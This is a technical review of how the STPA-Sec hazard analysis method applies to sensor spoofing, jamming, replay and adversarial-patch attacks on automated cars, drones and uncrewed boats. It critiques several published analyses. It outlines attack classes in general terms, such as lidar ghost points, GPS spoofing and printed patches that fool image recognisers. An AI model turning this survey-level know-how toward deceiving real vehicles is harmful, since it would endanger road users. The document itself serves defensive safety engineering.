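# STPA-Sec Analyses of Sensor Spoofing and Adversarial Perception Attacks on Automated Vehicles and Drones

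## How STPA-Sec works and how sensors are deceived

STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security) is a method for finding how an attacker could make a controlled system issue commands that lead to a loss, such as a death or a failed mission. Young and Leveson (2013) introduced it in *Systems thinking for safety and security* as an extension of STPA, a hazard analysis method that engineers already applied to aircraft, cars and power plants. STPA-Sec suits automated cars and drones because they rely on sensor readings to steer, brake and navigate. Researchers have shown that an outsider can falsify those readings with a laser, a radio transmitter or a printed sheet, without touching the vehicle.

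Most such vehicles handle sensor data in three stages. Perception turns raw measurements into a description of the surroundings, planning chooses a path, and control issues the steering, throttle and brake commands. In *SoK*, a survey of 48 attack studies, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out that each stage relies on the one before it being correct. A false object at the perception stage can therefore cause an emergency stop.

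### STAMP and inadequate control

STPA builds on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's model of how accidents happen. In this model, losses come from inadequate control, and broken parts are only one cause of it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contrasts this with the older practice of dividing a system into components, estimating how likely each is to fail, and combining the estimates. That practice works when components fail at random and behave the same alone as they do together. Software does not fail at random, because it does what its instructions specify every time, even where the specification is wrong.

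One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which had to shut down its descent engines when sensors on its legs signalled contact with the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced a false contact signal. The software requirements did not mention this, and the software cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up, even though no component had failed. Another case involved rental cars on Washington State ferries. The rental company had fitted the cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and tow trucks had to remove the cars.

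In STAMP's terms, both are failures to enforce a constraint on behaviour, such as the requirement that the engines run until the craft is on the ground. The controller that should enforce it may be a computer, a pilot, an air traffic centre or a regulator.

Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, with less effort. This claim deserves some caution because they teach the method and cite workshop presentations as evidence, but the case for using STPA on deceived sensors does not depend on it.

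### The four steps of STPA

The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis by listing the losses, which the stakeholders choose, and then the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A hazard has to be something the designers can influence. At a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a town is not. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint. For example, "the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles" becomes "the vehicle must keep a safe distance from obstacles".

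The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers, the commands they send down and the feedback they receive from below. Every controller has a control algorithm, which selects the commands, and a process model, which holds its current picture of the thing it controls. Leveson and Thomas call the contents of the process model "beliefs", whether the controller is a pilot or a chip. The diagram shows functions rather than wiring, and analysts usually leave out individual sensors until the last step.

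In the third step the analyst takes each command and looks for circumstances in which it would create a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with an airliner's automatic brake, and each has a counterpart in a car's automatic emergency brake:

- **Missing.** The airliner's brake does not act after landing. The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path.
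- **Wrongly given.** The airliner brakes during take-off. The car brakes hard on an empty motorway. Braking with too little force, or to one side, also belongs here.
- **Mistimed.** The airliner brakes too long after touchdown. The car brakes when it can no longer stop short of the pedestrian.
- **Of the wrong duration.** The airliner's brake lets go before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. The car releases its brake while still rolling towards the pedestrian.

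The description of an unsafe control action must state the actual situation and leave out the controller's interpretation of it. For example, "The autobrake brakes during take-off" is correct, while "The autobrake brakes because it wrongly registers a landing" mixes in a cause. This rule helps security analysis because the same unsafe command stays on the list whether a worn sensor, a software fault or an attacker caused it.

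In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes by identifying loss scenarios. A controller may issue an unsafe command because it has broken down, its algorithm is flawed, another controller gave it an unsafe instruction, or its process model is wrong. A safe command may also fail to reach the brakes. If the process model is wrong, the analyst looks for the reason. The feedback may have been false, correct but misread by the controller, late, or missing, or the design may never have provided it. For example, anti-skid braking on an airliner can make the wheel-speed reading briefly drop to zero. If the brake computer takes this to mean the aircraft has stopped, it will withhold the brake during landing.

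*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) keeps the same four steps but proposes a more formal procedure for the fourth, partly because newcomers get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Most of the work of analyzing deceived sensors is also in this step.

### What Young and Leveson changed

Young and Leveson's STPA-Sec starts from the outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept and works down to the vulnerable states that would permit them. Security analysts had usually started with the attacker, asking who might attack and by what route, then blocking the most likely routes. Young and Leveson see a threat as something that exploits a vulnerable state, so they focus the analysis on the structure that let the system enter that state. The steps are the same as in STPA, and the main difference is in the fourth, where the analyst adds deliberate acts to the possible causes.

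STPA-Sec adds very little to the written STPA procedure. When a scenario depends on feedback, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst ask how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read it. In their landing example, the brake computer may fail to register touchdown because the wheels slide on a wet runway without turning, or because a wheel-speed sensor has failed. STPA-Sec adds two possible causes, an adversary faking a low wheel speed or cutting the sensor's power.

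STPA-Sec saves effort by starting from unacceptable losses, which are few and change slowly, rather than from attacks, which are many and change from year to year. A constraint that keeps a vehicle safe when its feedback is false may also protect it against attacks that nobody has invented yet. In *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017) applied a modified STPA-Sec to a small reconnaissance drone and argued that designers may not need to fix a vulnerability that has no effect on the mission. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) proposed a single definition covering both safety and security, so that security would mean more than protecting information and keeping intruders out.

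In the fourth step, someone has to supply knowledge of which attacks are physically possible, because a list of losses does not include this. According to *SAMD* (2026), a paper on medical devices, some existing STPA-Sec software tools rely heavily on the user's knowledge of vulnerabilities and on manual effort. STPA is also a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists or a bad outcome seems unlikely, so an analyst with a hundred attack scenarios and a limited budget must use another method to rank them.

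Few published analyses of this kind cover deceived vehicle sensors, and their methods vary. *SAMD* cites only two applications of STPA-Sec to autonomous vehicles. *UniSTPA* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, lists vehicle studies that altered the method, one of which added a threat catalogue and a probability model. In *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) ran an ordinary STPA on a car's emergency brake and added sensor attacks at the end.

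### Why false sensor data suits the method

An analysis that looks for broken parts will tend to miss a deceived sensor, because the parts still work and only the process model is false. The lidar detects the light that reaches it, the software builds an object from the resulting points, and the brakes respond to the command.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft landing as a chain of this kind. While the craft is still in the air, vibration in its legs produces a touchdown signal. The process model changes to "on the ground", the computer disables the thrusters and the lander crashes. If an attacker's signal replaced the vibration, the rest of the chain would be the same. The controller can also be a person. Carter and colleagues describe an operator who orders an armed drone to fire while friendly forces are in the target area, because the sensors indicated that none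 were there.

With an adversarial patch, the camera records the printed pattern accurately, but the trained recogniser returns the wrong result. An analyst may record this as false feedback or as correct feedback wrongly interpreted, depending on whether the diagram places the recogniser with the sensor or inside the controller. The unsafe command is the same in both cases, but the fix may differ.

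Tracing each deception through to a command also guards against overrating attacks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones and reached a similar conclusion: a sensor error matters only if it survives the later stages of processing and changes how the vehicle moves. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey, *SoK*, likewise distinguish attacks that fool a single perception function from attacks that affect the vehicle's actions. An experiment on a single function can show that a recogniser makes mistakes, but not whether the car would have hit anyone.

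### How each sensor measures the world

A camera is a passive sensor that converts incoming light into an image. A neural network then draws boxes around objects in the image and gives each a label and a confidence score. Cameras are cheap and capture rich detail, and they are the only one of the four sensors here that can read a sign. They perform poorly in the dark. A single image contains no direct measurement of distance, so camera-only systems have to compute depth.

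Lidar fires infrared laser pulses and times their return. Because the light travels out and back, the distance to an object is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something about 30 metres away. Repeating this in many directions produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, from which software picks out the shapes of cars and people. The reliance on timing makes lidar vulnerable, because a pulse from another source that arrives at a plausible moment creates a point where there is no object.

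Automotive radar works with radio waves, usually in chirps whose frequency climbs steadily. By the time an echo comes back, the outgoing signal has moved on to a higher frequency, and the gap between the two grows with distance. The radar multiplies the transmitted and received signals,

s_beat(t) = s_tx(t) · s_rx(t),

and reads range from the frequencies in the product. The way these change from one chirp to the next gives relative speed. Radar keeps working in fog and rain, but its picture is coarser than that of a camera or lidar.

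Satellite positioning systems such as GPS give a vehicle its location but no information about its surroundings. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of transmission. The receiver works out its apparent distance to several satellites, known as pseudoranges, and calculates its location from these. According to Xu and colleagues, satellite positioning is vulnerable to spoofing because the receiver cannot authenticate the source of a signal. Vehicles usually combine the calculated location with data from an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation and can keep the position estimate updated for a while if the satellite signals are lost. Cars also compare their position with detailed maps to determine which lane they are in.

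Four classes of attack target these sensors. Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal that it processes as real. Jamming overwhelms or blinds a sensor so that it produces no useful data. Replay retransmits a genuine signal later or from another place, and is called meaconing when the signal comes from a navigation satellite. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make a learned image recogniser fail.

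| Sensor | Report under spoofing | Report under jamming | Report under replay (meaconing) | Report with an adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | A projected object or lane line, taken as real | A washed-out image | No separate case: a replayed picture is a projection | A missed, mislabelled or invented object |
| Radar | An object at a false distance or speed | No object, or noise | An echo of its own signal, as an object in the wrong place | No change: print does not affect it |
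| Lidar | Points where nothing stands, or a real object missing | Missing or scattered points | Displaced points | Little change from print, though specially shaped objects can mislead it |
| GPS | A position of the attacker's choosing | No position | A wrong position, from genuine signals | No change |

Researchers distinguish these classes differently. Xu and colleagues count relayed lidar and radar signals as spoofing. Shimizu and colleagues use "deception jamming" for signals that falsify a radar's reading of distance or speed, which is spoofing under the definitions above. Replay still merits a separate column because a replayed signal is a copy of a real one and can pass a check on its contents.

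The disagreement about jamming is more substantial. Xu and colleagues leave it out of their survey, arguing that blocking data gives an attacker no precise control over the vehicle and that jamming is generally easy to detect. Shimizu and colleagues include it, which seems the better choice for STPA-Sec, since an attacker doesn't need precise control to make an emergency brake fail, only to keep the radar from detecting the pedestrian. The effect of jamming then depends heavily on what the controller does when feedback stops. Leveson and Thomas single out controllers that assume a default value in that case. If the default is "road clear", the controller will treat the road as empty even when something is on it.

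### Hiding a real object and inventing a false one

For a car, the most important difference between deceptions is whether they hide a real object or create a false one. When a real object is hidden, the brake command is missing or late, and the car drives into something. A false object triggers an unnecessary brake command. Xu and colleagues describe how the resulting hard braking can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision, and how a phantom object in a junction can keep a car stopped at a green light.

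Faking an obstacle is hard. Zhang and colleagues analyse a lidar attack that creates a ghost vehicle ahead of the car. The attacker can place only a limited number of points, and only within a narrow angle. A ghost closer than 5 metres would force an immediate stop, but it remains difficult to produce against modern sensors and robust detection software. They judge a moving ghost at middle distance more feasible. The car's software tracks it over many frames, projects its path, predicts a collision and brakes. For this to work, the software must still accept the ghost as real after combining the lidar and camera data.

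The two kinds of deception also call for opposite design choices. If a car brakes on slight evidence, it is harder for an attacker to hide a pedestrian from it but easier to stop it with a phantom object. Requiring stronger evidence has the opposite effect. An analysis that covers only missed braking can therefore recommend a change that makes false braking worse.

Some attacks hide one object and invent another, as when a patch makes a vehicle read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. GPS spoofing instead falsifies the vehicle's own position. A drone may land, for example, because its process model wrongly puts it inside a no-fly zone. GPS spoofing can also hide objects. Xu and colleagues cite one attack in which a false position disrupted the correction that a car applies to its lidar data, so obstacles vanished from the output. In another, the false position made the car look for a traffic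 light in the wrong part of the camera image, and it ran a red light.

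## Setting losses, hazards and the control structure

In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole vehicle, and a spoofed signal is one possible cause of it. If a false satellite position makes a car search for a traffic light in the wrong part of the image and run a red light, the hazard is the car's presence in the junction. The false position and the misdirected search are causes. An analyst who confuses hazards with their causes can still fill in all the later tables, but the entries will list attacks and omit what the vehicle does as a result.

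### Choosing the losses

Some methods give stakeholders a list of losses to start from. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, propose four general losses: harm to people or animals, loss of physical property, loss of non-physical property such as data or reputation, and damage to the environment. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which fits STPA to the car industry's safety and security standards, lists injury, vehicle damage and leaked data for an automatic emergency brake. *UniSTPA*, which covers automated motorway driving, also lists injury and vehicle damage, and adds traffic disruption and the loss of users' trust.

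These choices determine which deceptions the analysis covers. If a phantom obstacle holds a car at a green light for ten minutes and nobody runs into it, this counts as a loss when traffic disruption is on the list of losses. The list that Li and colleagues used has no loss that fits. Their hazards include a vehicle that cannot perform its functions, but they link this hazard only to injury and vehicle damage. Drone analyses avoid this gap when they count a failed mission as a loss.

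### Keeping hazards apart from attacks

In Leveson and Thomas's template, a hazard statement consists of the system, the unsafe condition and the losses it leads to. "The vehicle is too close to an obstacle" fits the first two parts. If the subject of the sentence is a component, such as the brakes or the lidar, the entry describes a cause rather than a hazard. Their examples of this mistake include "brake failure" and "operator is distracted". A hazard must also be a state that the designers never want, which rules out "aircraft in flight", even though a flight can end in a crash. They advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard should define what is unsafe, and against listing more than about seven to ten hazards.

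STPA strictly keeps causes out of hazard statements because naming a cause too early narrows the search for others. If a hazard names lidar spoofing, inverting it gives the constraint "The lidar must not receive spoofed pulses", which designers cannot enforce because the attacker uses a separate laser at the roadside. That constraint would also do nothing about a dirty lens or a software fault that brings the car just as close to the obstacle. Designers can meet the broader constraint "The vehicle must keep a safe distance from obstacles" in many ways, for instance by making the vehicle slow down when two sensors disagree.

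Leveson and Thomas allow a second form of constraint, which requires the system to detect a hazard and limit the harm if prevention fails. When sensors are under attack, a car can detect that it is too close to a pedestrian only through feedback that the attacker has not falsified, so the constraint implies a need for some independent measurement.

The wording of a hazard also determines whether the analysis covers both hidden and phantom objects. Li and colleagues wrote that the vehicle "did not maintain a safe distance from surrounding vehicles or obstacles". Because "surrounding" includes the car behind, they could trace two opposite unsafe commands to the same hazard: failing to brake when an obstacle is too near, and braking when it is still far away. If they had written "too close to the obstacle ahead", needless braking would have led to no hazard and been left out of the analysis.

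An analyst can use sub-hazards to separate the effects of hidden and phantom objects. Leveson and Thomas start with the hazard of an aircraft coming too close to objects on the ground and ask what someone has to control to prevent it. They list deceleration, acceleration and steering, then derive more specific hazards from each, such as too little deceleration on landing, or deceleration late in a take-off run when the aircraft should continue. The same exercise for a car gives "deceleration is insufficient with an obstacle ahead" and "deceleration is excessive with traffic close behind". Neither sub-hazard refers to an attack, but a hidden object can cause the first and a phantom object can cause the second.

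Li and colleagues follow the rule for their first four hazards, but their fifth entry, "Vehicle is subject to unauthorized remote access", is an attack, and they label it a threat. They presumably added it because leaked data is one of their losses, and no position or speed of the car leads to a leak. A state such as "the vehicle discloses sensitive data" would have been better. Yu and colleagues have a similar entry for a digital car key. They call such entries vulnerabilities, which in STPA-Sec means system states that lead to a loss, not software bugs.

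### A worked caution: satellite navigation on an uncrewed boat

*Securing Navigation of Unmanned Maritime Systems* (Omitola, Downes and colleagues, 2018) applies STPA and STPA-Sec to the satellite navigation of uncrewed surface vessels, which are used for jobs such as surveying, port surveillance and search and rescue. The paper correctly quotes the method's definitions, including its definition of an accident as an event that results in a loss, such as injury, property damage, pollution or a failed mission.

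The paper's own list of accidents does not follow these definitions and includes no collision, grounding or failed mission. Its six entries are an unavailable navigation module, unauthorised disclosure of navigation data, "Received GNSS information are not genuine", a badly installed antenna, psychological error by users, and unintentional radio interference. GNSS stands for global navigation satellite systems, which include GPS.

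Because that first choice made the false signal the accident, spoofing became the hazard that leads to it, and the constraint required the navigation module to assure the integrity of the signals it receives. The module has little means of doing so. Omitola and colleagues themselves report that the signals are unencrypted and extremely weak, at about −160 dBW, and therefore open to interference.

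The third step of STPA calls for commands, but Omitola and colleagues reused their constraints as control actions. The seven actions include "NM assures integrity of GNSS data" and "NM mitigates jamming attack", where NM is the navigation module. These are goals, and assuring data integrity is never wrong, whereas a command to steer left can be, depending on where the boat is. Omitola and colleagues therefore answered "None" for all seven actions when they considered whether providing the action could cause a hazard. All ten of their unsafe control actions are in the column for missing actions, and the columns for timing and duration refer back to them.

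The main danger of spoofing belongs in the column where the study lists only "None." The study itself mentions a yacht whose autopilot and crew followed an adversary's course after false signals deceived the receiver. The steering commands were wrong for the yacht's true position, so they were unsafe commands that a controller provided.

A control structure drawn for the boat would probably have exposed the problem. The study has only the generic loop of controller, actuator, process and sensor, without an autopilot, a rudder or an operator ashore. In the table below, the right-hand column is this reference's own rewrite of the row on satellite data integrity.

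| Entry | Omitola and colleagues | This reference's own rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or loss | The received satellite data are not genuine | Injury, damage to a vessel, or a failed mission |
| Hazard | An attacker has altered or replayed the data | The boat is too close to the shore, shallow water or another vessel |
| Constraint | The module must assure the integrity of the signals | The boat must keep a safe distance from the shore, shallow water and other vessels |
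| Control action | The module assures the integrity of the data | The autopilot commands a turn |
| Not provided | A spoofing or meaconing attack | The autopilot commands no turn while the boat is heading for shallow water |
| Provided | None | The autopilot commands a turn towards shallow water while the boat is in a clear channel |
| Wrong time or order | Same as "not provided" | The autopilot commands the turn into a channel before the boat has reached the entrance |
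| Wrong duration | Same as "not provided" | The autopilot holds the turn after the boat has come onto a safe heading |

The rewritten version leaves out the spoofed signal because the analyst adds it in the fourth step, as one reason why the autopilot's estimate of its position is wrong. Replay, jamming, stray interference, a badly mounted antenna and an overtrusting operator can all lead to the same wrong turn. Five of the study's six accidents become causes of a single hazard, and only the disclosure of navigation data needs a separate entry. Omitola and colleagues left causal scenarios, the step where the attacks belong, to future work.

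Other parts of the study are sound. It distinguishes jamming, spoofing and meaconing, which matters because a boat with no position will behave differently from one with a false position. It lists accidental and deliberate corruption of the data side by side and gives both the same constraint, in keeping with STPA-Sec. It also lists people's over-reliance on satellite data as a problem, and the corresponding constraint requires the boat to have other sources of position and time. This is the only constraint in the study that would still help after a false signal had got through.

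### How finely to draw perception

In a control structure, an arrow from a sensor to a controller means only that the designers intend the sensor to send feedback to the controller. Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not imply the feedback will arrive or be accurate. They also recommend starting with few boxes. A remote pilot's command to a drone may pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a radio and a satellite, but the initial diagram needs only one arrow for the whole path.

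Perception can be drawn just as simply in the third step, with a single feedback arrow labelled "surroundings", because the unsafe brake commands are the same however the car detects an obstacle. The fourth step needs more detail. Suppose a car with lidar and a camera fails to brake for a pedestrian. The lidar data may have been false and the camera data true, but the rule for combining them favoured the lidar. An attacker may have spoofed both sensors, in which case a better rule would not have helped. Or perhaps the camera recorded the pedestrian and the recogniser missed her. These causes need different remedies, but with a single arrow the analyst can only record each one as "feedback is false".

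By the fourth step, the diagram should give each sensor its own path, with separate boxes for the recognition software and for fusion, which combines the sensors' outputs. The recognition software needs to be placed with particular care because its position determines how the analyst classifies an adversarial patch. Li and colleagues assign the whole perception function to the sensors in their control structure, but in their more detailed diagram the driver-assistance computer receives the lidar and camera data and works out the collision risk. An analyst using both diagrams could list the same patch twice, or leave it out of each, assuming the other covered it.

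### The roadside and the radio environment

Leveson and Thomas suggest drawing the system boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over. For a carmaker, these include the sensors, the software and the driver's display. A wall beside the road, a printed sheet on a sign and the radio signals around the car are outside the boundary.

Light from a street scene and signals from a satellite belong on the control structure diagram, even though they are neither commands nor feedback. Leveson and Thomas provide for such inputs. Drawing them shows which sensors share an input. A camera and a lidar observe the same physical objects, so a single specially made object might mislead both. A false satellite signal reaches neither sensor, but it may disturb the software that interprets their data.

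The boundary also depends on who does the analysis. A road authority can repaint a lane line or replace a defaced sign, so the roadside is inside the boundary for its analysts. One analysis of camera attacks, covered in a later section, includes road objects in its model. Omitola and colleagues include the staff who install the boat's antennas, which is reasonable because an operator can train and check them.

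Li and colleagues include the human driver as a controller who can see both the road and the dashboard display. In one of their scenarios, the driver does not brake because the display shows the assistance system working normally although a fault has disabled it. A spoofed lidar could create the same false belief without any fault, since the system would detect no problem. The driver's own view of the road is a feedback path that a laser aimed at the lidar does not falsify, and a diagram without the driver omits that path.

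### Adding components and data flows

A diagram of functions does not show where an attacker could get in. Friedberg and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with STPA-SafeSec, which combines STPA and STPA-Sec. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the method adds security constraints and maps the abstract control structure onto real components. The analyst works with a control layer, which shows functions, and a component layer, which shows the equipment that performs them. A function such as "measure the distance to obstacles" might map to a lidar unit, a cable and a processor. The analyst can then trace a known weakness in one of these components to the command it could corrupt.

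Li and colleagues thought STPA-SafeSec gave too little weight to a modern car's links with the outside world. Their physical component diagram shows sensors, controllers, network devices and connections, and adds the interfaces through which outsiders can reach the car. They draw the control structure first and then map it onto this diagram. In the emergency braking system, the lidar and camera send data to the driver-assistance computer, which sends commands through a second control unit to the brake module. A telematics unit links the car's network to the internet.

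On this drawing, needless braking can start at the lidar, if an attacker sends false light into it, or at the telematics unit, if an attacker breaks in and forges a brake command on the network. Requiring every unit on the network to prove its identity makes forging a command much harder, but it doesn't stop false light, because a genuine lidar sends the resulting points. To cover deceived sensors, the analyst should therefore treat the lidar's window and the satellite antenna as interfaces, alongside the Wi-Fi and USB connections. Li and colleagues trace these routes in loss scenario trees, which belong to a later step.

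Li and colleagues based their control diagram on an experimental vehicle they already had, but Leveson and Thomas argue that STPA is most efficient before anyone has made such design decisions. Drawing the abstract structure first reduces this drawback, because a change of hardware then alters the mapping from the structure to the hardware but leaves the hazards and unsafe commands intact.

Yu and colleagues depart further from the original method, in response to earlier criticism that STPA-Sec gives little guidance on deliberate causes and overlooks data that plays no direct part in control. Their extension, STPA-DFSec, replaces the control structure with a diagram of functions connected by data flows. Each function takes inputs, processes them with an algorithm and produces outputs. The analyst looks for functions that do not run, run under improper conditions or run at the wrong time,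 rather than for unsafe control actions. The causes may lie in the function itself, its inputs, the way other functions call it, its computing resources or its links.

Yu and colleagues tried both STPA-Sec and the data-flow version on a system that locks and unlocks a car by smartphone over Bluetooth. Every loss scenario from STPA-Sec had a counterpart in the data-flow analysis, which also produced extra ones, such as an attacker tying up a processor so that a function finishes too late. But a single data-flow scenario often corresponded to several STPA-Sec scenarios, each for a different use of the system. Yu and colleagues conclude that the data-flow version shows which function a problem occurs in, while STPA-Sec shows the situation in which it occurs. The same people carried out both analyses, which they acknowledge may have influenced the result.

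The example contains no deceived sensor, but its breakdown by function suits perception, where data pass from sensor to recogniser to fusion. Two changes would be necessary. The data flow has to start outside the vehicle, with the light or radio waves that reach the sensor, because the attacker acts there. The analyst should also restore the question about duration, which the extension folds into timing, because a brake that releases too soon is a separate hazard. The data-flow diagram cannot replace the control structure here. A false object in the recogniser's output is dangerous at motorway speed but may be harmless in a parked car, and only an analysis of commands in their situations shows this difference.

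### Driving models trained end to end

To draw any of these diagrams, the analyst must be able to tell perception from planning. In an end-to-end driving system, developers train the whole chain from sensor data to driving decisions together. *UniSTPA* distinguishes modular systems, which keep recognisable parts with interfaces between them, from monolithic ones, in which a single model turns sensor data into commands. Ordinary STPA draws either kind as one box. *UniSTPA* divides the box into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, but only for modular systems.

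The framework also extends the control structure back into development, so that it covers gathering information about road scenes, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. It treats developers as controllers, and their omissions count as unsafe control actions. One example is leaving the harsh contrast at tunnel entrances out of the training scenes. *UniSTPA* is a safety analysis and contains no attack scenarios, but by the same logic, leaving altered road signs out of the training set would be an omission that an adversarial patch could exploit.

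One of its 14 sample entries is directly relevant to spoofing. In it, the data-processing stage fails to resolve conflicting sensor data at high speed. Its listed causes include a rule that wrongly gives one sensor priority and poor calibration between sensors. A spoofed lidar that contradicts an accurate camera would produce the same conflict. The resulting requirements include a running estimate of each sensor's reliability. The entry exists because the diagram shows data fusion separately, which is a reason to draw it that way. But strictly speaking, fusion doesn't issue commands, and treating it as a control action brings back some of the looseness of the boat study. It would be cleaner to record the failed fusion as a cause of a wrong steering or braking command.

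*UniSTPA* gives no answer of this kind for a monolithic model. *RL-STPA* (2026), which concerns controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), likewise starts from the observation that STPA's steps fit engineered components and need reinterpretation for trained neural networks. The early steps still work, because losses, hazards and unsafe commands do not depend on what is inside the controller. The fourth step is difficult because the analyst can no longer follow a false reading from the recogniser to the planner. The remaining option is to falsify one input at a time, leave the others true, and observe which commands the model issues.

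## Finding attack scenarios for automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a manageable system for analysing attacks on sensors because it has only one job. It measures the distance and relative speed of the nearest object ahead, and warns the driver or applies the brakes if a crash is imminent. Shimizu and colleagues, most of whom work at Mitsubishi Electric, analysed a car that does this with radar, cameras and lidar. They first carried out an ordinary STPA, then linked published attacks on these sensors to its results. They do not call this STPA-Sec, but it produces the same kind of list, in which every attack leads to an unsafe command.

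### One chain from constraint to attack

The analysis begins with an executable model of the car, which lets engineers run and improve the design from early in development. Shimizu and colleagues extracted the control structure from that model and kept it as small as possible. The version in their Japanese technical report, *Evaluation Framework for Sensor Attack Resistance* (Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2022), has four boxes: the braking computer, the vehicle, the driver and the object ahead. The computer issues brake and warning commands, and receives the object's position from the sensors, along with the car's own position and speed. The driver can also brake and accelerate, and sees the object directly.

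They then defined five safety constraints. The one they follow through the analysis, SC1, requires the car to brake within a defined time, slow down and stop when the nearest object in front is within a defined distance. The designers have to supply both values. The Japanese report also includes a constraint that forbids AEB from slowing the car when no collision would occur, so the analysis covers phantom objects as well as hidden ones.

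The analysis produced 21 unsafe control actions, 14 of which concern AEB. The other seven presumably belong to the driver, the only other controller in the diagram. The published example for SC1 is a missing command. *Framework for Evaluating Sensor Attack Resistance* (Shimizu, Mori and colleagues, 2022), the English version of the report, describes it as "The brake control command is not transmitted to the vehicle", after which the car collides. This wording is imprecise because STPA distinguishes a command the computer never issued from one lost on the way to the brakes.

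In the hazard scenario, a sensor problem produces a report that the road is clear when an object is there. The computer accepts the report and never issues a brake command. The scenario does not yet include an attacker, and the sensor problem could equally come from a dirty radar cover.

The last step introduces the attacks, and the 2021 paper gives two attack scenarios for this chain. In one, an adversarial patch disturbs object detection, so the camera fails to detect a pedestrian and AEB does not work. In the other, jamming keeps the radar from detecting the pedestrian, with the same result. Both scenarios trace back to SC1, so anyone who later tests the car knows to check whether it braked in time.

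### Hint words

To find the hazard scenarios, Shimizu and colleagues used hint words, which are short prompts in STAMP Workbench, a software tool for STPA. Each prompt describes a general way for a control loop to go wrong. The two they quote are "Control input or external information wrong or missing" and "Inadequate or missing feedback, Feedback Delays". The analyst applies each prompt to an unsafe control action and writes down a scenario wherever the prompt suggests a believable cause.

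For the missing brake command, "missing feedback" suggests a sensor that does not report the pedestrian. "Feedback delays" suggests a report that arrives too late for the car to stop, and "external information wrong" might suggest a false speed reading from another unit. The prompts mainly help analysts avoid overlooking possible causes. An analyst who immediately thinks of a sensor missing the pedestrian may not consider an attack that only delays detection, which can also cause a crash.

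Shimizu and colleagues found 15 hazard scenarios for 21 unsafe control actions. That is a small number, since a single unsafe command usually has several possible causes. The number is probably small because their simple diagram puts all the sensors in one box, which makes "a sensor does not detect the object" a single scenario.

Hint words name only kinds of fault, so the analyst still needs to know which attacks could cause them.

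### Grouping attacks by their effect

That knowledge came from the research literature. Shimizu and colleagues collected attacks relevant to a car with these three sensors and sorted them into 11 types according to the event that each one causes. The 2022 report lists 11 attacks and divides them by purpose, depending on whether the attacker obstructs detection or deceives it:

| Sensor | Obstruction | Deception |
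|---|---|---|
| Radar | Jamming | False distance; false speed; impersonation of a genuine signal |
| Camera | Patch that hides one object; patch that disrupts detection as a whole; altered road markings | Projected image that the camera takes for a pedestrian or car |
| Lidar | Light shone into the sensor; absorption of the sensor's own light | Impersonation of a genuine signal |

The simulator that Mitsubishi built to test the scenarios supports all of these except the altered road markings and the projected image.

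Analysts match attack types to hazard scenarios by the events they share. For example, an attack that stops the radar from detecting objects matches a hazard scenario in which a sensor does not detect an object. Shimizu and colleagues obtained 102 attack scenarios in this way. Pairing every attack type with every hazard scenario once would have produced 165, so they probably left out combinations that make no sense, such as jamming that produces a phantom pedestrian.

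This arrangement makes the analysis easy to update. If researchers publish a new way to make a lidar miss a pedestrian, the analyst can file it under an existing type, and every hazard scenario linked to that type will then apply to the new attack. The losses, constraints, unsafe control actions and hazard scenarios don't change. An attack with a new effect takes more work, because the analyst has to create a type for it and go through the hazard scenarios again, but the constraints should still hold.

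The list of known attacks has grown considerably since 2021. Khan and colleagues distinguish 20 methods of attacking perception and add one that combines an infrared laser with lidar spoofing. They designed it to defeat systems that merge data from several sensors, and tested it in simulation. This attack does not fit the published format, which assigns only one sensor to each attack scenario. An analyst could add rows for pairs of sensors, but would then have to work out what the braking computer does when two of its three sources supply consistent but false data.

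### Limits of the published list

The scenarios leave out that question even for one sensor. They go directly from "the camera fails to detect the pedestrian" to "AEB does not work", as though the radar and lidar did not matter. This may be true of a car that brakes only when its camera confirms an object, but in a car that brakes on any sensor's report, the patch alone would have no effect. Shimizu and colleagues found an example in their own simulation, where a camera saved a car whose radar they had jammed.

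The cause is the control structure, which puts the sensors in the same box as the braking computer. Shimizu and colleagues say they did this for brevity, and their simulator does model each sensor and the merging of their data separately. But they derived the scenarios from the simple diagram, so the list has no entry such as "the computer discards the radar's correct report because it conflicts with the camera's". Zhang and colleagues use stricter rules to trace sensor attacks through a driving system. They start with the attacker's physical act, such as a patch or a laser, and record a new error each time the disturbance passes from one module to the next. Applying these rules to the patch would require an analyst to explain how the camera's error got past the other sensors.

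Merging the sensors also hides a difference between the two listed attacks. Both entries give "incorrect output" as the cause, under sensor failure. A patch may make the recogniser report an empty road with high confidence. A jammed radar may return noise or nothing, which designers could program the computer to treat as a warning sign. The two attacks ought to be separate hazard scenarios.

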